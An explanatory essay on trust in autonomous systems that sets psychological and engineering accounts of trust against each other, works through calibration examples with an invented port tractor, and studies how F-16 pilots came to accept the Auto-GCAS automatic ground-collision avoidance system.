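# Trust problems in deploying autonomous systems and how implementation teams can recognise and respond to them

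## What trust means in psychology and in engineering

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, flight programs that take over the controls to stop an aircraft hitting the ground, and software agents that do office or programming work for someone. The implementation team is the group of people who put such a system into service and keep it there, including engineers, trainers, operations staff and those who deal with regulators. Many of the team's difficulties concern trust. Users may rely on the system for tasks it does badly or refuse to use it for tasks it does well, and officials may doubt the evidence for it or the people who supply that evidence. Psychologists and engineers have both written at length about trust, but they mean different things by the word.

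In an invented example, a container port buys a self-driving tractor to carry containers between the quay and the storage yard. For each trip, a driver in a control room can let the tractor steer itself or steer it remotely. The contract allows at most 3 botched trips in 100, and the tractor passes its acceptance test by botching 28 of 1,000. October is wet, and the drivers watch roughly one trip in ten end with a container askew across a lane. By the end of the month, most of them have switched the automatic mode off. They leave it off through a dry November, when the tractor would have made about half as many errors as the drivers did.

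Real operators have done much the same. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. They also give the opposite case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

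Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system or an organisation does. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system do the task. Trustworthiness means the qualities of a system or organisation that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. At the port, the drivers' trust and reliance fell together in October, but the tractor's trustworthiness had not changed since the day of the test. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its performance. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its performance justifies, and under-trust means trusting it less.

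The quarrel at the port was an emergent trust problem because nobody foresaw it when they drew up the contract. Such a problem is a mismatch or dispute over trust that appears only once users or regulators encounter the system. Trust repair is what a team says or does to restore justified trust after a failure. A team has a responsive practice if it has a routine for finding emergent trust problems and responding to them by changing the system, its use or the team's own conduct.

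### The psychological account

The idea of trust as willingness to be vulnerable comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that this person will do something that matters to the truster. The truster has something to lose, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other person.

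This rules out some things that look like trust. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody would trust that manager with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust, knowing that a powerful boss would punish the colleague for any harm. The cooperation looks like trust, but the employee is taking hardly any risk.

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may trust an excellent analyst with its figures but still keep that analyst away from an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity unless the truster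 accepts that principle. The three can vary separately, and a shortage of any one may be enough to undermine trust. For example, a junior colleague might not confess a mistake to a mentor who has fine skills and a spotless record but seems to lack benevolence.

People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know much about the other party. In the model, a person acts on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The result then changes how they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity the next time.

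The definition applies to a party whom the truster perceives as acting by choice, so it is unclear how far it extends to machines. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who sows a crop and needs rain. The farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to trust. A self-driving tractor falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. It acts on instructions that somebody wrote for a reason, but it has no goodwill or ill will towards the drivers.

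Lee and See deal with this by broadening the definition. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Willingness to be vulnerable is closer to an intention, so that definition places trust one step later. The last step matters most to an implementation team, because many things besides intention can affect whether people use a system. A driver who trusts the tractor may steer by hand because setting up the automatic mode takes longer than the trip. A driver who distrusts it may leave it on because the shift manager insists. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. A log of who switched what on and off therefore records reliance rather than trust, and a team that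 wants to know whether people trust the system has to ask them.

Lee and See also recast the three qualities. Ability becomes performance, integrity becomes process, and benevolence becomes purpose.

| Between people | With automation | What a driver at the port might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a domain | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often does it leave a container askew? |
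| Integrity: keeping to acceptable principles | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Can it find the lane markings on wet tarmac? |
| Benevolence: wishing the truster well | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Did the port buy it to help us or to replace us? |

The analogy is weaker in the bottom row because automation has no intentions of its own. Lee and See say that it embodies those of its designers. A driver's doubts about purpose are therefore doubts about the vendor or the port's management, and better performance may not reduce them. A driver who expects to lose a job to the tractor has little reason to care about its error rate. Drawing on research in organisations, Lee and See warn that efforts to demonstrate reliability can fail when they ignore concerns about values.

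Trust in people and trust in machines can also develop in a different order. According to Mayer and colleagues, integrity matters most at the start of a relationship between two people, because each can ask third parties about it, and evidence of benevolence builds up later. A new machine may have no record of performance, only a brochure or briefing that explains what it is for. Early trust may then rest almost entirely on purpose, which makes it more volatile than trust that has several bases.

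Once people start using the system, trust leads them to rely on it, relying on it lets them watch it work, and what they see changes their trust. When trust falls, people may rely on the system less and so see less of how it performs, which can keep their trust low. The port's drivers cannot observe how the tractor steers while they are steering it themselves, so after October they see nothing that might persuade them to let it steer again, and the vendor could repair the fault in November without the drivers noticing.

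Trust also lags behind events. In laboratory work that Lee and See summarise, a first-order differential equation described how trust changed after a fault. Such an equation has the general form dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is trust, P is the level of trust that present performance would justify and τ is a time constant. The gap between T and P closes quickly at first, then more slowly. With an invented τ of five days, a driver's trust would cover about 18 per cent of the gap after one wet day and 63 per cent after five. If the weather changes from day to day, the driver's trust never catches up with the system's performance.

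### When relying on a system makes sense

Calibration in the simple sense covers only whether trust is too high or too low. Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or to a particular time and situation (temporal specificity). The port example shows why a team needs all three.

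Relying on a system is sensible when the expected cost of its errors is lower than the expected cost of doing the job oneself. Write q for an error rate and c for the cost of one error, with the subscripts s for the system and p for the person, and h for the effort of doing the task by hand. Then the rule is to rely when

q<sub>s</sub> × c<sub>s</sub> < q<sub>p</sub> × c<sub>p</sub> + h.

The figures in the following table are invented, and losses are in minutes of work. A driver's error wastes less time than the tractor's because the driver notices it at once.

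| Per trip | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 trips | 800 | 200 |
| Tractor's error rate | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of a tractor error | 30 | 30 |
| **Expected cost of relying** | **0.3** | **3.0** |
| Driver's error rate | 2% | 3% |
| Cost of a driver error | 20 | 20 |
| Effort of steering by hand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected cost of steering by hand** | **0.9** | **1.1** |

The sensible policy is to rely in the dry and steer in the rain. Over 1,000 trips it costs 460 minutes.

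Suppose a driver believes that the tractor fails on 2.8 per cent of trips whatever the weather. That belief is right on average, because 8 errors in 800 dry trips and 20 in 200 wet ones make 28 in 1,000. At that rate, the driver expects to lose 0.84 minutes a trip by relying on the tractor, which is less than steering by hand would lose in either kind of weather. The driver therefore always relies on the tractor and loses 840 minutes over the 1,000 trips. This trust is calibrated overall but lacks specificity, and in rain it is over-trust.

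A driver can notice the rain and still adjust too little for it. A more observant driver might put the failure rate at 2.6 per cent in the dry and 3.6 per cent in the wet, which again averages 2.8. Since 3.6 per cent of 30 minutes is 1.08 minutes, just under 1.1, this driver relies on the tractor in the rain as well. The fault here is poor resolution, because the driver's estimate changes by only one percentage point when the tractor's performance changes tenfold.

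The drivers who switched the tractor off made the opposite mistake. They saw one trip in ten go wrong in October, assumed the same would happen in all weather, and steered every trip by hand, which lost 940 minutes per 1,000 trips. On these figures, blanket refusal is slightly worse than blanket reliance, and each loses about twice as much time as the sensible policy.

Lee and See point out that experts seldom do this arithmetic consciously, and that people also judge trust by analogy and feeling, using cues that automation can remove. They quote an operator who used to know how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable without those cues. A driver in a cab would feel the wheels slip, but someone in a control room would not, so that cue has to be replaced, for instance with a warning when the yard is wet. The rule also leaves out supervision,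 which catches some of the system's errors but takes attention. Where an error could kill someone, that harm outweighs every other term, so small differences between the two error rates determine the result.

If a team's survey asked only "how often does the tractor fail?", the first driver would appear perfectly calibrated. Asking separately about dry and wet days would reveal the problem.

### The engineering account

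Engineers, by contrast, start with the system. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, cites the international standards body ISO, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a demonstrable, verifiable and measurable way. The white paper distinguishes this from trust, which it describes as partly reasoned, partly emotional and hard to quantify.

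Showing that a system is trustworthy begins with a specification of what it must do and in what conditions. For automated vehicles and similar machines, these conditions are called the operational design domain. For the tractor, it might cover certain lanes, a top speed and a range of weather. Without a specification, the later steps have nothing to check the system against. RAi UK finds that a lack of systematic specifications is one reason checks on AI systems fail to give results that anyone can trust.

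Testing then samples the system's behaviour. If a machine completes n trials without an error, and the trials resemble real use, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. So 300 error-free trips support a claim of less than 1 per cent, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million. These claims depend mostly on how closely the trials resemble real use. The port's test resembled a year's use but still misled people about any given week.

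*Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024) treats verification as the process of obtaining evidence that a system meets a specified property. Formal verification is the kind that obtains this evidence by mathematical proof. Engineers write a model of the system, state the property in a precise language (for example, that the tractor never moves while the gate to its lane is open), and prove that no sequence of events in the model can violate it. A proof covers every case in the model, which testing cannot do, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out. If the model assumes that the gate sensor cannot stick, and the sensor does stick, the tractor may move while the gate is open despite the proof.

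Assurance is evidence, organised into an argument, that gives others justified confidence in a system. The argument usually has a main claim (the tractor is safe enough to work in this yard), narrower claims that support it, and tests, proofs and records that support those claims, with the assumptions written out so that critics can challenge them. A team can also use assurance as a working method while it builds and runs the system.

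Some systems fit this scheme badly. RAi UK reports progress with machine-learning systems that have a defined operational design domain, but much less with general-purpose models, which have too many uses to list in advance. Different organisations may have built parts of the same system, which makes it unclear who must show what. Ambiguity also arises when engineers turn a regulation into technical requirements.

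Even if everything goes well, the engineering account of trust leaves out the user. An engineer can specify, test, prove and argue correctly, and the drivers can still switch the tractor off because they cared about something other than a limit on average errors. ISO's definition does mention stakeholders' expectations, but somebody has to find out what those are, and at the port the contract recorded only the buyer's.

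The psychological account has the opposite gap, since it explains why people trust a system but cannot by itself show whether they should. People respond socially to technology, as Lee and See note, so a machine's pleasant manner might raise trust in it without reducing its errors. A psychologist cannot say that a driver over-trusts the tractor in rain without the engineers' figure for how it performs in rain. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) connects the two accounts through what it terms the trustworthiness assessment process, by which a person forms a view of how trustworthy a system is. The person's trust rests on sound expectations only when that assessment is accurate.

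### Whether calibration is too narrow a goal

Since the 1990s, much of the research on trust in automation has aimed at calibration, which means giving people the right information about a system so that they trust it the right amount. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not the John Lee who wrote with See) think this will not be enough in the long run. They trace the approach to a picture of work in which one person supervises one capable machine at a well-defined task and mainly has to notice when it goes wrong, so that showing the right information at the right time would fix a trust problem.

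A lot of work is messier, because the parties know different things, their goals conflict, and someone must decide under uncertainty. In such work, more information can make matters worse, because a tired operator may hand both the task and the feeling of responsibility to the machine. Chiou and Lee therefore treat the person and machine together as the smallest unit worth studying. They want the machine to have responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations change. Besides displaying its error rate in rain, a responsive tractor would offer to hand over control before a shower arrived, early enough for the driver to finish the current job, and would check whether the driver had missed the offer.

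One of their criteria is that the machine should put shared goals first ("the commander's goals" in their military example), even when these conflict with what its operator wants. A machine that did this well might serve the organisation but lose the operator's trust.

One advantage of calibration is that teams can measure it. A team can ask drivers how often they expect the tractor to fail in the wet, compare their answers with the log, and see whether a new warning light narrows the difference. Responsivity has no such test yet. Chiou and Lee accept the criticism that the relational view still has to be made usable in design. They cite *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences* (Poornikoo and Øvergård, 2023) for the principle that a useful concept must be testable and falsifiable, and say they know of no instrument for assessing responsivity in human-machine systems.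 Their own instrument is at an early stage. A group of specialists listed 15 issues that might affect an operator's trust and sorted them into five criteria: ability, human-centredness, collaboration, contextualisation and prioritisation. They are fully reviewing 315 of the 2,981 titles found in a literature search. So far they have found support for each criterion, but they chose the criteria before looking for support and had not yet run the trial with human participants.

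The reply is sound within limits, but researchers who study calibration have not agreed on their terms either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between trust and reliance. The confusion matters in practice. In a 1994 experiment that the review describes, information about an expert system improved people's calibration but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Definitions also vary in research on robots. Of 34 articles that de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, ten did not define trust and about as many made up their own definition. Six used Lee and See's definition and two used that of Mayer and colleagues. Nine measured trust with questions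 written for the study.

Still, a team putting a system into service next month can measure calibration in each condition but cannot yet measure responsivity. For that team, the objection is more useful as a reminder of what the measurements are for. If drivers over-trust the tractor in rain, the team can give them better information, but it can also improve the wet-weather steering or change the handover to suit the way the drivers work. The reason for having a responsive practice is that the team can adapt to the people around the machine when the machine cannot.

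### Ten interviews in the defence sector

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard asked people in defence and security what trust meant to them. Over a year, they held ten hour-long online interviews through a partner organisation given the pseudonym DSAS. The interviewees included two army majors (one a helicopter pilot and instructor), an air force veteran with 23 years' service who had also worked as a test engineer and regulator, an army reservist, a designer of autonomous submarines and a head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing.

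The researchers identified three ways in which interviewees talked about trust. In absolute trust, a person hands over control completely, which one interviewee called "the ability to be hands off". Interactional trust is conditional and changes with experience, such as when a drone told to turn right does so and reports back. Self-based trust rests on the speaker's own capacity to understand the system, check it and take over, which one interviewee described as "me knowing" that it works.

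According to Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, these ways of talking varied with role. People in less senior positions, mostly in land forces and used to acting on orders, leaned towards absolute trust. Pilots leaned towards self-based trust because they had to know they could cope if the system failed. People in technical, security and intelligence posts took the middle position and kept their judgement open. The pattern is plausible, but the quotations only partly support it. The submarine designer defined trust as being hands off, the same army major gave examples of both absolute and self-based trust, and the helicopter pilot clearly described interactional trust. The remark that best expresses trust under orders, "I trust something because I'm told to", came from the veteran who had been a regulator. By the standard of Mayer and colleagues, that remark arguably describes cooperation under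 authority rather than trust.

The researchers also asked whether knowing about technical safeguards, such as verification, changed how far people trusted a system. They conclude that detailed explanations and knowledge of mathematical verification can raise confidence. Their evidence comes from interviews, and nobody measured trust before and after an explanation. An adviser on gun systems, for example, held that the more you know about how a system works, the more you trust it and yourself. A human factors engineer said that people with a technical background know when to intervene and when to leave the system alone, which describes better calibrated trust rather than higher trust. Technical knowledge also doesn't always correct people's expectations. An engineer who programs underwater vehicles admitted, "I still treat them like if they were a dog", expecting an intuition that the engineer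 knew they lacked.

Verification may not win over a system's users. One interviewee observed that a person can acknowledge that a system is trustworthy and still distrust it. The former regulator said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, and wanted to give them visual indicators instead. He also wanted users to trust that a system will achieve the outcome without expecting to predict exactly what it will do. It may be hard to persuade them, because the underwater-vehicle engineer's trust dropped at even slight variations in behaviour, and a system that adapts to its surroundings will vary in how it behaves.

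Ten interviews cannot show how common any of these attitudes is. All ten participants came through one organisation, where a research director helped recruit them, and employees could not discuss some subjects. Four of the ten work on human factors or on teaming between people and machines, so thinking about trust is part of their job. The list of participants describes nobody as a junior soldier, although the claim about absolute trust concerns people low in the hierarchy. The researchers call their typology illustrative. A team could use it to prepare for conversations, since a pilot who asks how to override the system needs different information from an operator who wants to hand over control and stop watching.

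### How a regulator's trust differs

The drivers at the port judge the tractor by watching it, which a regulator can seldom do. An official who licenses a system may never use it, and a wrong decision would put other people at risk. The official relies on an assurance argument supported by test results and incident reports. Most of this material comes from the organisation that wants the licence.

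A regulator therefore has to assess both the system and the party that describes it. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, argues that trust in AI properly concerns the whole arrangement of people, data and processes around a model, and that developers often use the word in this sense while users mean something closer to trust in a person. A regulator needs both ideas of trust. It should examine the evidence as an engineer would, by asking about specification, tests and assumptions, and it can assess the organisation by asking about its ability, benevolence and integrity. However, Mayer and colleagues built their model of these three qualities for one individual trusting another and cautioned that it may not apply to other relationships.

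Integrity probably matters most of the three, because a company has an obvious motive to present its product well. Mayer and colleagues say that judgements of integrity depend partly on the consistency of past actions, what credible third parties say, and whether words match deeds. A regulator can therefore look at whether a company's reports are complete and whether it volunteers bad news. Audits and certificates help, and RAi UK notes that confidence in them often serves as a proxy for trust, which is hard to measure directly. But supervision can make integrity harder to judge because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, good behaviour under strong controls may look like a response to the controls and so earn little trust. A company shows more about itself by reporting an incident it could have kept quiet than by reporting one because the law requires it.

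The two kinds of trust also recover differently. Lee and See report that trust in a machine tends to recover after a passing fault, though not at once. They also cite research on organisations in which rules and legal remedies failed to restore trust after someone had violated basic values, and sometimes damaged it further. Suppose the port's tractor had needed a licence, and the vendor's engineers had seen that 20 of its errors occurred in 200 wet trips but sent the licensing office only the accurate total of 28 errors in 1,000 trips. Repairing the wet-weather steering might satisfy the drivers within weeks, but the licensing office would still have to wonder whether the vendor's other averages hid similar problems.

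## An automatic crash-avoidance system and its fighter pilots

F-16 pilots in the US Air Force can switch off a system designed to save their lives if they stop trusting it, as the port's drivers could with their tractors. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. It came out of nearly three decades of research by the manufacturer, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and entered regular service in 2014.

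The system addresses accidents that aviators call controlled flight into terrain, in which a properly working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot does not notice it coming or cannot respond. Some pilots no longer know which way is up. Others faint in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from their brains. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Accidents of this kind account for 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a notice from the US military's media service.

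Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe the system in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The program locates the aircraft over a stored digital map of the terrain, predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a profile it builds of the ground ahead. If the path is about to meet the ground, the program rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control as soon as the threat has passed. It contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, so engineers can inspect its rules. It acts on its own for only a few seconds at a time, and most pilots will never need it.

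Pilots nevertheless resisted it fiercely, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators. Fighter pilots learn to rely on themselves, and this system would take control of the aircraft from them in the middle of a manoeuvre. Some decision-makers also believed that good pilots don't crash, which gave them little reason to fund a system that prevents crashes. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak".

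### Why warnings were not enough

Fighters already had systems that warned of an impending collision with the ground but left the pilot to pull up. In an account on Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, a pilot recalls that the F-16's earlier system worked but usually warned late or at very low altitude, and that it produced nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. Niedober and colleagues identify three weaknesses in such systems: pilots turn them off because of nuisance warnings, a pilot who has fainted or is disoriented cannot respond, and even an alert pilot may misread the warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly.

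False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare, a problem hospital staff also face with automatic alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real threat arises once in 50,000 flights and the warning always catches it, but also goes off needlessly once in 500 flights. Over 50,000 flights the pilots hear 101 alarms, of which 100 are false. A pilot with 1,000 flights has probably heard about two false alarms and no real one, and is right to think that the next alarm will be false. But pulling up needlessly only spoils an attack run, while ignoring a real alarm leads to a death, so it makes sense to obey even when the chance that the alarm is real is only 1 in 101. Switching the warning off is therefore under-trust, even though the pilot's belief about the alarms is accurate.

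Ground warnings considerably reduced these accidents across civil and military aviation before the gains tailed off. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and in 2005–06 a Pentagon safety council prepared a business case for Auto-GCAS. The council found, however, that the rate at which fighters flew into the ground had not changed despite numerous warning systems, and that the fighter fleet could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The case also appealed to people who cared more about aircraft than safety programmes. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports an estimate of $65 in aircraft preserved for every dollar spent.

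### Three rules in order of rank

The designers worked from three rules, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, and the second is not to impede the pilot's mission. Avoiding a collision comes third, even though it is the purpose of the system.

The order of the rules matters when they conflict. If the program cannot distinguish an aircraft in danger from one on a low attack run, the second rule outranks the third and the program must wait. In rare cases, it may then act too late to save a pilot whom an earlier recovery would have saved. The designers accepted this because pilots can switch the system off, and it then prevents no crashes. Suppose one version prevents 98 per cent of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off for three flights in ten. If dangerous moments are spread evenly over all flights, it prevents about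 69 per cent of crashes overall, compared with 90 per cent for a version that intervenes less readily but stays on all the time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the detailed requirements that engineers developed from the first two rules. To avoid harm, the automatic recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a component that the system depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery and to start one manually. To avoid interference, the recovery must not start during landings, and the pilot must be able to choose a level of protection or turn the system off. The terrain map must be accurate enough to prevent nuisance activations.

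These requirements address the fear of interference by reducing how often the program takes over and letting a conscious pilot overrule it when it does. An unconscious pilot cannot overrule the program but most needs it to act. The requirements don't specify how long the program should wait before acting. To decide that, the designers needed to know when an automatic recovery stops feeling like interference.

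### The nuisance budget

By 1996 the US Air Force had run out of money for the project, so the development team looked for partners abroad. Sweden joined, and the first joint flight tests, in 1997, were meant to measure what pilots would consider a nuisance.

The team defined this by the time left before impact, where earlier work had used height above the ground. Height is a poor guide because an aircraft flying level at 300 metres may be safe, while one descending at 200 metres a second will hit the ground in a second and a half. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and recovered by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt as they started to recover.

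The anxiety ratings helped the engineers check whether the time of a pull-up reflected the pilot's real limit. A pilot who pulled up early and felt no anxiety had probably moved sooner than intended, and one who pulled up late and felt very anxious had probably waited too long.

The tests identified the point after which pilots no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance, and the last point at which the aircraft's hardest possible pull-up will still clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues report that the time between these points, the nuisance budget, was about 1.5 seconds.

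The following timeline shows one dive. The budget and the pilot's reaction time come from Niedober and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Seconds into the dive | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | Last useful moment for a warning, if the pilot takes 2 seconds to react |
| 4.5 | Pilots reach their comfort limit; any earlier recovery is a nuisance |
| 5.2 | The automatic recovery starts |
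| 6.0 | Last moment at which the hardest pull-up clears the ground |
| 8.0 | The aircraft hits the ground if nobody has pulled up |

The budget runs from 4.5 to 6.0 seconds. Without errors, the program could wait until 6.0, but its map, its estimate of the aircraft's position and its prediction of the pull-up all contain them. Suppose these need margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The recovery then has to start 0.8 seconds early, at 5.2, which is well within the budget. If the margins came to 1.8 seconds, it would have to start at 4.2, and pilots would object. Because the rule against impeding the pilot outranks the rule about collisions, the engineers would have to improve the map or the sensors rather than accept the earlier start. Koltai and colleagues describe the recovery as starting with 1.5 seconds left, which would use the whole budget.

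The first row of the table contains the best argument for automatic control. Earlier research had shown that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning that leaves time to react must therefore sound at least 2 seconds before the last moment to begin recovery, but pilots regard anything more than 1.5 seconds before it as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system for this task. A system that takes control can therefore interfere less than one that only warns, because it can wait until a pilot would already have acted.

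The 1.5 seconds came from pilots who were deliberately flying at terrain they knew was there. A more cautious pilot would pull up earlier, before the automatic recovery began. A bolder pilot, or one intent on completing an attack, might find the recovery too early. The automatic pull-up also has to be as aggressive as a pilot's own, because a gentler one would have to begin sooner and would be a nuisance.

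### Interviews with test pilots

Before Auto-GCAS went into service, researchers from a university, NASA and the Air Force questioned 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with it. The pilots, 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65, had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. They filled in an online questionnaire, then the researchers interviewed them and searched the transcripts for common themes.

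Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report four factors behind the pilots' trust. The most important was that the system avoided false alarms, and pilots became much more accepting once they stopped worrying that it would interfere. The second was reliability. Engineers had designed the system to prevent about 98 per cent of such crashes, and the test pilots had seen it work. The third was a pair of chevrons on the transparent display in front of the pilot. They move in from the sides as a collision approaches and meet when the recovery is due, so the pilot knows when to expect it. The fourth was that the system recovers with a wings-level pull at 5 g, which pilots learn to do in training.

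These factors fit Lee and See's account, in which trust in automation rests on performance, process and purpose. Reliability concerns performance, and the chevrons and the familiar pull-up help pilots understand the process. Avoiding false alarms is partly about performance, but Koltai and colleagues also connect it with purpose, because pilots could take the threshold as a sign that the designers had their interests in mind.

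Most of the pilots also strongly agreed that they trusted the program's engineers and managers, and some said that their opinion of the team had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. Pilots were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot, rather than a manager or engineer, presented it. For an implementation team, who gives the first briefing may therefore matter almost as much as what it covers.

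In a survey, the pilots rated how much automation they would accept on a scale from 1 (the person does everything) to 10 (the computer does everything and decides whether to tell the person). About two-thirds chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did. That is a high level for people who dislike giving up control. Of 15 engineers who took a similar survey, 80 per cent chose the same level.

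Eleven pilots also marked on a graph how their trust had changed. One axis showed the system's capability, the other showed their trust in it, and a diagonal line marked perfect calibration. Pilots generally placed their first impressions well below the line and their present views just under it. They called the remaining gap healthy scepticism. However, the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves, so the graph shows only that they felt well calibrated. A pilot who wrongly thought that Auto-GCAS worked at low speeds could place a mark exactly on the line and still over-trust the system.

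One engineer, asked to guess where the pilots would place themselves on the graph, marked two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. Two points were more informative than the one the graph allowed for. A pilot may trust the system to save the aircraft but still switch it off because of the interference, and a single rating would hide that reason.

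The interviews also revealed signs of trouble. A number of pilots said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves, which could lead them to switch it off. False stories were also circulating, including one that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, when that aircraft had never carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else. Koltai and colleagues blame the long development, the confusing acronyms and possibly rumours from opponents. Better engineering would not have corrected any of this, because the pilots were judging a system they had never used.

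### Whether the chevrons invite riskier flying

The designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one pilot reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Such a pilot over-trusts the system if the new habit relies on it to prevent a crash when it may not, for instance because a sensor has failed.

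The chevrons might make this worse. They show how much room is left, so a pilot in a low-level fight could use them as a gauge and fly until the chevrons almost touched. But they also tell the pilot that a recovery is near, which makes the system easier to understand and gives the pilot a chance to pull up first. Test pilots who worked on developing the system typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

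Both groups had a point, and interviews could not settle the matter. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that would give only some pilots the chevrons and compare each pilot's altitude to a baseline. If the pilots with chevrons flew lower, the worry would be justified. Simulators are less stressful than real flying, so finding no difference would not entirely rule it out.

The system's supporters may have added to the problem by how they promoted it. Combat equipment tends to get funded ahead of safety equipment, so they presented Auto-GCAS to decision-makers and pilots as an improvement in both. This was a sensible way to seek funding, but it risked encouraging what the researchers feared most about over-trust, which was that pilots would use Auto-GCAS as a combat tool.

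### Operational pilots

The test pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the pilots unusually positive about it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year field study of ordinary squadron pilots, who had not helped to develop the system. The study was designed to follow them as they used it and to record their concerns as they arose.

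Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year of their study in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, how well they understood it, what they thought of its displays, what stories they had heard about it and whether it affected their flying. The interviewers had set topics but could pursue whatever a pilot brought up. The pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well, and the researchers judged that they trusted it appropriately.

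The squadron pilots' trust changed with experience, as the test pilots' had. They kept a healthy scepticism, and reliable performance shaped their trust, above all the lives the system had saved. Few pilots will ever be rescued by the system themselves, so most of this evidence has to come from other pilots' rescues. In one case, the system recovered an F-16 after an allied pilot lost consciousness during training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the pilot later met the engineers and test pilots of the squadron that had tested the system. A story like this can show people that a system works when they have no chance to see it for themselves, and the port's drivers lacked that kind of evidence.

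Pilots reported that activations did not damage a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers. Some people in the culture think good pilots don't crash, so a pilot might well have feared embarrassment after a rescue, and an embarrassed pilot has a motive to switch the system off or keep quiet about the rescue. The finding is encouraging for the Air Force, though pilots may judge a colleague more harshly among themselves than they tell an interviewer they would.

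When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware rather than the software. This preserved their trust in the software, and it was reasonable if a faulty sensor really was the cause. But the software must not start a recovery while a component it depends on has failed, so a hardware fault can leave the aircraft just as unprotected as a bug would. A pilot who dismisses repeated faults as "only hardware" could judge the software accurately and still overestimate how well the whole system protects the aircraft.

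The field study also found that the display cue announcing a recovery (the chevrons) could change how pilots flew on operations, so the test pilots' worry remained after the system entered service. The implementation team did respond to problems found in the field after delivery, and the same test squadron continued to test the fixes.

### What pilots say and what they do

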